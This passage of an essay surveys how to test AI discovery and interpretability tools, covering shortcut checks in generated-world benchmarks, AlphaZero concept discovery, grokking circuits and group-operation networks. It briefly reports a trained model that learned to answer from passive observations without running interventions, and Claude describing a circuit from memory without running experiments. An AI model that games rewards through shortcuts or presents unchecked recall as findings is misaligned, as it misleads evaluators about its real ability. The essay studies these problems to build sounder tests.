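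A prior-only baseline would not detect this problem, because the clue appears only in the measurements. Without them, an analyst choosing between a chain and its reverse will be right half the time. To use the clue, the analyst combines some evidence with knowledge of the generator, as *Pando*'s tree-vote baseline does. The tester therefore also needs baselines that use the evidence crudely and ought to fail.

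### Testing each level for shortcuts

*Openhagen Worlds* (Lorup, 2026) requires such baselines for any level included in a test. The suite has 27 kinds of generated world, including faulty circuits, buggy programs and sets of chemical reactions, at 178 levels of difficulty. An agent runs experiments within a budget and then submits an answer, which a program marks right or wrong.

Before admitting a level, Lorup generates 64 worlds for it and has several scripted policies play them. A level has to meet three conditions:

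- An ideal reasoner solves at least 75% of the worlds. It keeps track of every hypothesis that fits the evidence and chooses the experiment that best separates them.
- The strongest plausible policy that doesn't reason from the evidence solves at most 25%.
- Each of the shortcuts on a list solves at most 35%.

On one of the easiest levels, the agent has to find one contaminated sample among 32 with five tests, each of which can combine any number of samples. Halving the candidates with each test always finds it, because 2⁵ = 32. An agent that tested five samples individually and then guessed among the rest would be right in 6 of 32 cases, or 19%.

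One of the shortcuts submits the correct answer to a different world from the same level, which would succeed often if the generator kept producing the same answers. If answer r has probability p(r), copying works with probability

sum over r of p(r)²

Copying is never right more often than the best blind guess, and it can be right much less often. If one answer comes up 55% of the time and all the others are rare, copying is right about 30% of the time, which is under the limit, but always giving the common answer is right 55% of the time. Designers should therefore test that policy as well.

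Lorup also guards against answers from memory. The suite excludes famous instances, such as the twelve-coin counterfeit puzzle, textbook rules from rule-finding experiments, and well-known causal networks. The generator computes each world from its level, its number and a key. The key for the test worlds is never distributed, so someone with the generator can make similar worlds for practice but can't reproduce the test.

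An identifiability filter discards worlds in which the permitted experiments can't separate the right answer from a wrong one. A question about the direction of our three-variable chain would fail this filter if the agent could see only correlations, but would pass if the agent could set B to a chosen value and see whether A or C responded. Without the filter, an agent that reasoned carefully from the evidence might do no better than chance, while knowing the generator could still help it.

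### Shortcuts that the check misses

Lorup acknowledges that the check can't exclude shortcuts that nobody has written. This is a serious limitation. Researchers had been testing algorithms since at least 2018 on simulations where sorting by variance works as a shortcut, but Reisach and colleagues didn't publish that baseline until 2021. A check designed in 2018 would probably have left it out.

The check also doesn't apply to every shortcut written for Lorup. In one kind of world, the agent has to tune two nested control systems, and one shortcut policy tunes the outer system as if the inner one worked perfectly. This policy solved between 44% and 72% of the worlds on the longest levels. Lorup reports this result but doesn't use it as a reason to reject those levels.

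A shortcut with a true success rate of 40% would stay within the 35% limit by chance in about one in five sets of 64 worlds. Lorup reduces this risk by testing the harder levels on two separate sets.

Training a model on generated worlds can reinforce a shortcut even if it rarely works. Lorup trained a small language model this way. On questions about the joint effect of two causes, the trained model answered from passive observations, without intervening, in 19 of 24 cases, compared with 5 of 23 before training. This shortcut gives an acceptable answer only 7% to 16% of the time, but the model's overall success rate on these questions was nearly as low, so training put little pressure on the model to avoid it. Lorup recommends also checking which experiments an agent ran before rewarding a correct answer.

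Other researchers could look for missing shortcuts if they had the generators, but Lorup's company offers them only under licence. If the code were public, the secret key would still protect the test worlds, but it would be easier to train models on very similar ones.

### Giving agents the hidden rules

An agent that fails in an unfamiliar world may not have found the rules, or may have found them but been unable to use them. Telling the agent the rules helps separate these explanations.

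*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) uses 70 text games that experts wrote by hand. The player knows neither the rules nor the goal. In one game, lilies grow only on the graves of roses, and in another, voles run away from beetles. Handwritten games avoid the regularities of a generator, though their writers' habits may introduce others. The researchers keep 49 of the games private.

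Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 of the 70 games. When Battleday and colleagues gave it a short description of the rules and the goal, with no advice on strategy, it won 69 and almost stopped using the sandbox that many of the games provide for experiments. For this model, finding the rules was most of the difficulty. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5, won 50 games without help, and at least one person beat each game on a first attempt.

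*WITNESS* (Ning, Liu et al., 2026) makes the same comparison with grid puzzles, in which the player draws a path that has to satisfy a hidden rule. An automated pipeline turns an idea for a rule into a game with many levels. It discards any level that certain simple strategies can solve without the rule, or that random play solves too often. These filters rejected 97% of candidate levels.

A language model also plays each game without being given its rule, to check that a player can discover it. Ning and colleagues rejected five of 42 candidate rules, most often because models couldn't learn them. This check serves a similar purpose to an identifiability filter, but it also favours rules that language models are likely to propose.

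The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people take, and is close to 100 for a model that solves every level about as efficiently as a person. Knowing the rules raised Opus 5's score from 59.9 to 97.8, but raised the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B's only from 8.0 to 10.1. The small model could barely play the games even when it knew how they worked, so its low score without the rules is poor evidence about its ability to discover them.

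Four of the eight games in this comparison combine rules from the video game *The Witness*, which may have been covered in the models' training data. On 17 private games with newly generated rules, Opus 5 scored only 30.6 without help. Familiarity could explain part of the gap between the two sets, though the private games may be harder.

### Worlds with hidden quantities

*UNSATZ* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) generates worlds that look more like science. Each world is a short program, often a set of equations for how several quantities change over time. In some of the 20 subject areas, the generator draws a random network of influences and builds each equation from a fixed list of responses, such as a growth rate that levels off. Up to two quantities may be hidden from the agent.

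In one ecological world, each of two populations lives on its own resource and uses up the other's. The agent can measure the populations but not the resources, so it might wrongly suppose that the populations compete directly. It has to buy experiments, such as holding one population fixed, and then propose a program in the language used to generate the world. A separate fitting procedure estimates the program's numerical coefficients, so agents don't lose marks for poor curve fitting.

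Random generators rarely reproduce textbook science. In 12 of the 20 areas, Ji and colleagues discard any world whose equations match one of 300 named laws. Only about one candidate in 20,000 matched in the two generators they examined.

Each agent's program is scored on conditions outside the usual range, on interventions and on longer runs. Of the 80 worlds, 64 are deterministic, and an agent solves one of these if its program's average error on the hardest of the three groups of tests is below a tenth of the system's own variation. Across all 80 worlds, GPT-6 Astra solved 48, Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, and seven other models solved between 17 and 24. Standard equation-fitting and neural-network methods together solved 14 of the 64 deterministic worlds. Four agents repeated 18 worlds with every quantity visible and still failed in 55 of 72 attempts.

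Ji and colleagues took the true program, which they had not given the agents in these runs, and fitted its coefficients to the data from each of the agents' 490 failed attempts. The fitted program passed the hidden tests in 268 cases, or 55%. They conclude that the agents mostly lacked the right structure, not the right data. This is convincing up to a point, but it shows only that the data were sufficient for someone who already knew the structure. Choosing that structure over its rivals may take more data than fitting its coefficients.

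Ji and colleagues accept a world only if the true program, fitted to experiments that the agent could have run, passes the hidden tests. This guarantees that a good answer exists, but a program with a different structure might pass too. Of 230 successful programs, 224 differed from the true program in their terms, and 25 had a different number of hidden quantities. Ji and colleagues accept such programs on purpose, because different formulas can describe the same behaviour.

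They also tested whether knowledge of one world carries over to another, using pairs of related worlds that share a mechanism and control worlds that lack only that mechanism. Agents that started with a correct program for the first world solved the related one in 15 of 42 attempts, compared with 5 of 64 for agents without one. In the control worlds, the figures were 2 of 42 and 1 of 64. Some agents had found the correct program themselves and may have been stronger to begin with, but strength alone should have helped in the control worlds too. A mechanism that remains useful in a new setting is much closer to structured knowledge than anything in a random decision tree.

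### Real variables with invented causes

*Searching for What Matters* (2026) introduces OpenHypBench, which keeps the variable names of real datasets and the range and frequency of their values, but invents new causal links. It has 15 datasets on subjects such as health and online shopping, with 53 to 65 variables each and 351 planted mechanisms in total. For example, it might test the claim that customers become six percentage points more likely to leave once 47 days have passed since their last purchase. Decoy variables correlate with the real causes but have no effect of their own.

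The agent sees only the data and the name of the outcome. The scoring program carries out the intervention that each hypothesis describes and checks the direction and size of the effect. The best system scored 0.49 on F1, which reflects both false claims and missed mechanisms, and the strongest alternative scored 0.35. In most failures, the system noticed a relevant variable but got the form of the effect or its conditions wrong.

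Shop owners would probably expect customers who haven't bought anything for weeks to be more likely to leave. The language model Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the candidate mechanisms, so another language model might well think of similar ones after reading the variable names. Exact thresholds would be much harder to guess. A prior-only baseline and a version with neutral variable names would show how much guessing contributes.

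### From simulated worlds to trained networks

All of these results concern black-box discovery. The algorithms and agents worked from measurements or from the effects of their own actions, and none analyzed the internals of a neural network that had learned the world's dynamics.

To turn a generated world into an interpretability test, a designer would first have to train a network on it and confirm that the network had learned the planted dynamics. Accurate predictions on ordinary data wouldn't show this. A network trained only on passive records of our three-variable chain doesn't need to represent the chain's direction, because the reversed chain can produce the same correlations. An analyst who understood that network perfectly might therefore score zero on causal order. The training data would need to include interventions, and the designer would need to test the network on new ones,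 much as Ji and colleagues test the agents' programs.

The analyst should not have access to the simulator, or to unlimited answers from the network, which would be almost as useful for running experiments. The tester could compare analysts with and without access to the network's internals, as in *Pando*, and should ask both groups to describe the hidden mechanism. As with altered laws, the marking would have to allow for networks that predict correctly by a method other than the hidden mechanism.

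Regularities in the generator could still produce false successes. If a network learns by reducing squared error on unscaled data, the variables with the most variance dominate its training and may also produce the strongest internal activity. A tool that only ranked variables by activity might then seem to have found the causal order. To test for this, the designer could choose weights and noise so that variance falls along the chain, train a second network, and check whether the tool now reverses the order.

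## Extracting structured knowledge: chess and group arithmetic

Analysts who plant a rule in a network can check their interpretation against it. When the network learns something that nobody planted, they need other evidence that they have read it correctly. Chess is a good source of such evidence because strong players can try out what they are taught. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without ever seeing a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* nevertheless reports that many human chess concepts can be accurately predicted from the program's internal activity. However, searching for human concepts can only find ones that people already have.

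### Chess concepts that people lacked

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. In any position, the search produces a preferred line of play and others that it rates lower. The researchers recorded the network's activations along both kinds of line and looked for a list of weights, v, that scores the preferred line at least as high at every step t:

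v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations on the preferred and rejected lines, and the dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and summing the results. Among the lists of weights that meet these conditions, the method picks the one with the smallest total size, which leaves most weights at zero. If the plan is to prevent something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. The method does not require anyone to specify the concept beforehand.

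Many such lists could be meaningless, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. To test whether a concept was teachable, they showed positions that exemplify it to another AI agent that lacked the concept, and kept the concept if the agent then improved faster at playing such positions. To test whether it was new, they fed positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network, and kept the concept if it contained information found only in AlphaZero's games.

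In one example, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack a weakened black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to regroup on the other side of the board. This plan is slow and takes pressure off the king, but no other plan keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that any label oversimplifies it.

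Schut and colleagues then worked with four leading grandmasters, including current and former world champions. The grandmasters tried to find the best moves in some positions, studied AlphaZero's moves in others, and then took another test. The researchers report that the results suggest the grandmasters got better at finding AlphaZero's moves.

The grandmasters' scores before teaching are a prior-only baseline, so their existing knowledge can't explain the later gain. Practice might explain it, and four players are too few to rule that out. The grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's moves and never saw its weights. Its internal activations only determined which positions they studied. Teaching a second group with AlphaZero positions picked at random would show how much that selection helped. Even so, this is the kind of result that Daniel Filan could not find for Go.

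Schut and colleagues conjecture that human players have fixed expectations about which concepts matter in which positions, while AlphaZero has learned its own. If so, a grandmaster's experience is a misleading prior in exactly the positions where the grandmaster could learn most from AlphaZero.

### A lead from a DNA model

A scientific finding extracted from a model can be tested without the model. Goodfire, an interpretability company, examined Pleiades, a model built by the company Prima Mente that can detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. Goodfire found signs in the model's internals that the lengths of the fragments were informative, so it trained a much simpler model on fragment lengths alone. Given one person with the disease and one without, this model would rank them correctly about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding previously known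 markers raised this to 84%.

Goodfire reports that the result held up in an independent group of people. But this was a pilot study, and the 95% confidence interval for the first figure runs from 56% to 95%, or from little better than chance to nearly perfect. Fragmentomics, the study of DNA fragments, also already existed, so a specialist might have proposed fragment length without looking inside Pleiades. Asking specialists for their guesses beforehand would have provided a baseline.

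No laboratory experiment tested the idea. Laboratory experiments on the Kempner Institute's *PROTON*, a neurology model, tested the model's predictions rather than an explanation of its internals.

### Adding numbers by turning a circle

Small arithmetic tasks allow firmer checks, because an analyst can run the network on every possible input. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer that had learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, here one with 113 numbers. The network first memorised its training examples and only much later began to get new ones right, a pattern called grokking.

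The network turns each number into an angle. On an ordinary 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 10 becomes 300° and 5 becomes 150°. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle and combines them using two identities from trigonometry:

```
cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y
sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y
```

For 10 + 5, this gives:

```
cos = (0.5)(−0.87) − (−0.87)(0.5)  =  0
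sin = (−0.87)(−0.87) + (0.5)(0.5)  =  1
```

The angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90°, or 3 o'clock, the right answer. The network finds it by giving each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is the angle per step. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes the same steps.

In the example, 3 scores 1, but its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87. With 113 numbers the neighbours would score 0.998, so a single circle separates the answers poorly. The network therefore uses several circles with different step sizes. Adding a second circle to the 12-hour clock, with 150° per hour, gives the right answer a total of 2 and its neighbours 0. The highest-scoring wrong answers are now two hours away, with a total of 1.

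Nanda and colleagues could see this because they knew Fourier analysis, which breaks a pattern into waves of different frequencies. A unit's responses to the numbers 0 to 112 may look jumbled, but if they are a sum of a few waves, their Fourier transform has a few tall peaks. They then tested their explanation by removing particular frequencies from the network and checking the effect.

Fourier analysis let the researchers describe the network's real mechanism briefly, but knowing Fourier analysis didn't give them the answer. Someone guessing how a network adds modulo 113 would more likely suggest that it adds the numbers normally and subtracts 113 if the total is too large. The network's behaviour could still have shown that the researchers' description was wrong.

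The result is now famous, so a language model could recite it and sometimes be correct. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds that a model that produces images of the answers uses the same identities. But *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that networks without attention can learn algorithms that don't depend on these identities, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which different training settings produced different circuits. An analyst who knows the published answer still has to check which mechanism a particular network uses.

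### The wrong order for multiplication

Researchers who applied the Fourier transform used to study modular addition to networks trained on modular multiplication found a mixture of nearly all frequencies. This suggested that the networks used a different and less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that the mixture came from the choice of transform, because waves over the numbers in the order 0, 1, 2, 3 suit addition but not multiplication.

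Seven is a small enough modulus to show the right order. Every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, if multiples of 7 are ignored:

| Power of 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Starting from the zeroth power, the powers of 3 leave remainders 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 when divided by 7. In this order, multiplication becomes addition of powers on a clock with six positions. For example, 4 is the fourth power and 5 is the fifth, and 4 + 5 = 9, which wraps round to 3. The third power is 6, which matches the remainder when 4 × 5 = 20 is divided by 7. When *The Discrete-Log Clock* uses waves suited to this order, only a few frequencies remain and the neurons form clean groups.

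The network receives each number as a separate symbol, so its input does not include the numbers' usual order, although the analysts expected that order to matter.

### Two explanations of one network

A sharper disagreement arose over permutations, which are ways of rearranging objects. Five objects have 120 permutations, and doing one after another always has the same effect as a single permutation. Because every permutation can also be undone, the 120 form a group, as do the numbers on a clock under addition. The network receives two permutations as arbitrary symbols and must output their combination. There are 14,400 possible pairs. In the version that *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) describes, the network trains on 40% of them, which leaves 8,640 for testing.

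Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the explanation of modular addition. In place of angles they used representations, which assign a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined permutation. They proposed that the network looks up the matrices for its inputs a and b, multiplies them, and scores each possible answer c by

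tr(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹))

where ρ stands for the representation, c⁻¹ undoes c, and tr, the trace, adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. In the simplest representation, the trace is the number of objects that end up where they started. If c is correct, undoing it puts all five objects back. If c is wrong, at most three are back in place.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network and found that almost every neuron sorted the permutations into cosets. A coset is the set you get by combining one permutation with every member of a smaller group inside the full group. For example, the 24 permutations that move the object in place 5 to place 1 form a coset. They found no evidence that the network multiplied matrices, apart from a one-dimensional case that tracks whether a permutation is even or odd.

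A neuron can test for this set without calculating the whole answer. The first permutation moves the object from place 5 to some place k. The combined permutation is in the set only if the second then moves that object from place k to place 1. So the neuron assigns each place a different value from −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. It adds the value of the place where the first permutation sends the object from place 5, and subtracts the value of the place from which the second moves an object to place 1. The result is zero only if the two places match. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pair of starting and finishing places, are enough to identify any of the 120 permutations.

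These two mechanisms produce similar scores, so the outputs alone could not show which one the network uses. If the combined permutation and a candidate answer put three objects in the same places, they share three of these cosets. Applying the combined permutation and then undoing the candidate would also leave three objects where they started. Stander and colleagues argue that this is why the network's outputs match the trace even though it never multiplies the matrices.

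They therefore tested the coset explanation by intervening in 128 trained networks. A neuron outputs zero for a match, but also whenever its sum is negative, so a second neuron has to check the opposite sign to rule out a negative mismatch. If the coset explanation is right, letting each neuron output the absolute value of its sum should help. With this change, accuracy stayed perfect and the remaining error in the networks' confidence fell further. Reversing the sign of only one input's values reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both left it unchanged.

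### A partial settlement

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that both earlier teams had missed. A representation can rearrange a small set of vectors, as the rotations of a tetrahedron rearrange its corners. For permutations of five objects, the usual set has five vectors, evenly spaced in four dimensions. Each neuron compares one pair of vectors from the set, so covering all the pairs takes at least 25 neurons. The resulting values fit the representation that Chughtai and colleagues described and are constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues observed.

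The new explanation also shows why the networks learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size. The less common one needs at least ten vectors and so 100 neurons.

Wu and colleagues tested each explanation by turning it into a program that proves a minimum accuracy for a network faster than running the network on all 14,400 inputs. The guarantee must hold even if the explanation is wrong, so a false explanation can't inflate the result. The new explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks they trained, in about a third of the time it took to check every input. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the networks. The coset explanation guaranteed nothing for any network, and Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from the representation explanation either.

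A guarantee of zero doesn't prove an explanation false, because the program may set the guarantee too low when the explanation leaves details open. But the earlier interventions were weaker evidence for the coset explanation than they had seemed, because when Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network that the explanation could not fit, the results again seemed to support it.

Knowledge of group theory helped at every stage, since noticing that a neuron is constant on cosets requires knowing what a coset is. It also let two research teams each see a different half of the same structure and mistake it for the whole. Stander and colleagues found the work difficult even though they could test every possible input and draw on a century of mathematics, advantages that people who study large models don't have.

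### Would skill with random rules carry over?

A tool that recovers random rules may not recover knowledge like this. In *Pando*, the relevant facts are labelled fields, and the verdict at one leaf of a tree can't be predicted from the verdict at another. A tool can do well by scoring the fields one at a time. In the permutation networks, a single neuron is almost useless for finding the answer, and AlphaZero's concepts appear only over a sequence of moves. The Random Hierarchy Model is closer to these cases because its features combine into larger ones, but those combinations are also arbitrary.

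This argument rests on how the cases differ, and a direct comparison would be better evidence. Researchers could score several tools on random trees and on networks whose mechanisms they now understand, such as those that learned modular addition. If the same tools performed best on both, success on random rules would be a reasonable guide to success on such networks.

Failure on random rules may be an equally poor guide to whether a method can extract structured knowledge. The Fourier transform revealed how a network adds, but it would be little help in finding out whether a car-buying rule uses colour. An analyst can legitimately use prior knowledge to suggest a description and then test it on the network, but Claude described the indirect-object circuit from memory without running any experiments.

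A designer can prevent that kind of guessing while keeping an analyst's knowledge useful. For example, the designer could use addition modulo 113 and give the numbers random new labels. Each answer is then equally likely, so a blind prediction is right one time in 113. Yet the rule takes only about 600 bits to specify, compared with about 87,000 for an arbitrary table of the same size. An analyst who knows about groups could look for an order of the labels in which the network's activity forms waves, as happened with multiplication, but would have to find that order in the network or in examples of its answers.

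Defenders of random rules can reply that a method that can't recover even a simple random rule from a model hasn't been shown to recover anything. *Pando* defends its trees as an easy case on similar grounds. The reply is convincing when all of a method's successes involve familiar rules, because the analyst's own knowledge could explain them all. It is weaker when there is independent evidence, such as Wu and colleagues' guarantees. It also applies only to the kinds of rules that the method is supposed to handle. A Fourier transform isn't meant to recover decision trees, but a method meant to describe any language model's features in words should be able to find the fields that a tree uses.

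### Nonsense syllables

Psychologists have argued about this trade-off since the 19th century. Hermann Ebbinghaus wanted to study memory by itself, but found that people's knowledge of their language affected how well they recalled poems and stories. He therefore made up thousands of syllables, each with a vowel between two consonants. *Visual memory* gives TET, WEZ and HUR as examples. Ebbinghaus, his own main subject, learned random lists of these syllables until he could recite each list perfectly, then tested himself again later.

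His measure of memory also allowed for a baseline. *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure of memory performance* gives it as

(L − Lₜ) / L

where L is the time it took to learn a list and Lₜ the time it took to relearn it after a delay t. Relearning a list in half the time gives a score of 0.5.

Even invented syllables had old associations. *Verbal Working Memory as Emergent from Language Comprehension and Production* quotes Ebbinghaus on the "almost incomprehensible variations" in how hard they were to learn. *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve*, a modern Dutch repetition of his work, started with 2,100 possible syllables and removed those with too much meaning, much as designers filter a generator's output.

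The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett objected in *Remembering* (1932) that removing meaning also removes what memory normally works on. When he had English readers retell an unfamiliar Native American story, they tended to drop or change details that didn't fit their expectations. Bartlett saw those expectations as part of how people remember, whereas Ebbinghaus would have treated them as contamination.

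Bartlett's objection is weaker against a test of an interpretability tool by itself, because the tester wants to know what the tool reveals about the network, not what the analyst already believed. The objection is stronger when the test is of how much an expert could learn with the tool, since experts will use what they already know. Ebbinghaus also used poems to check his findings from syllables.
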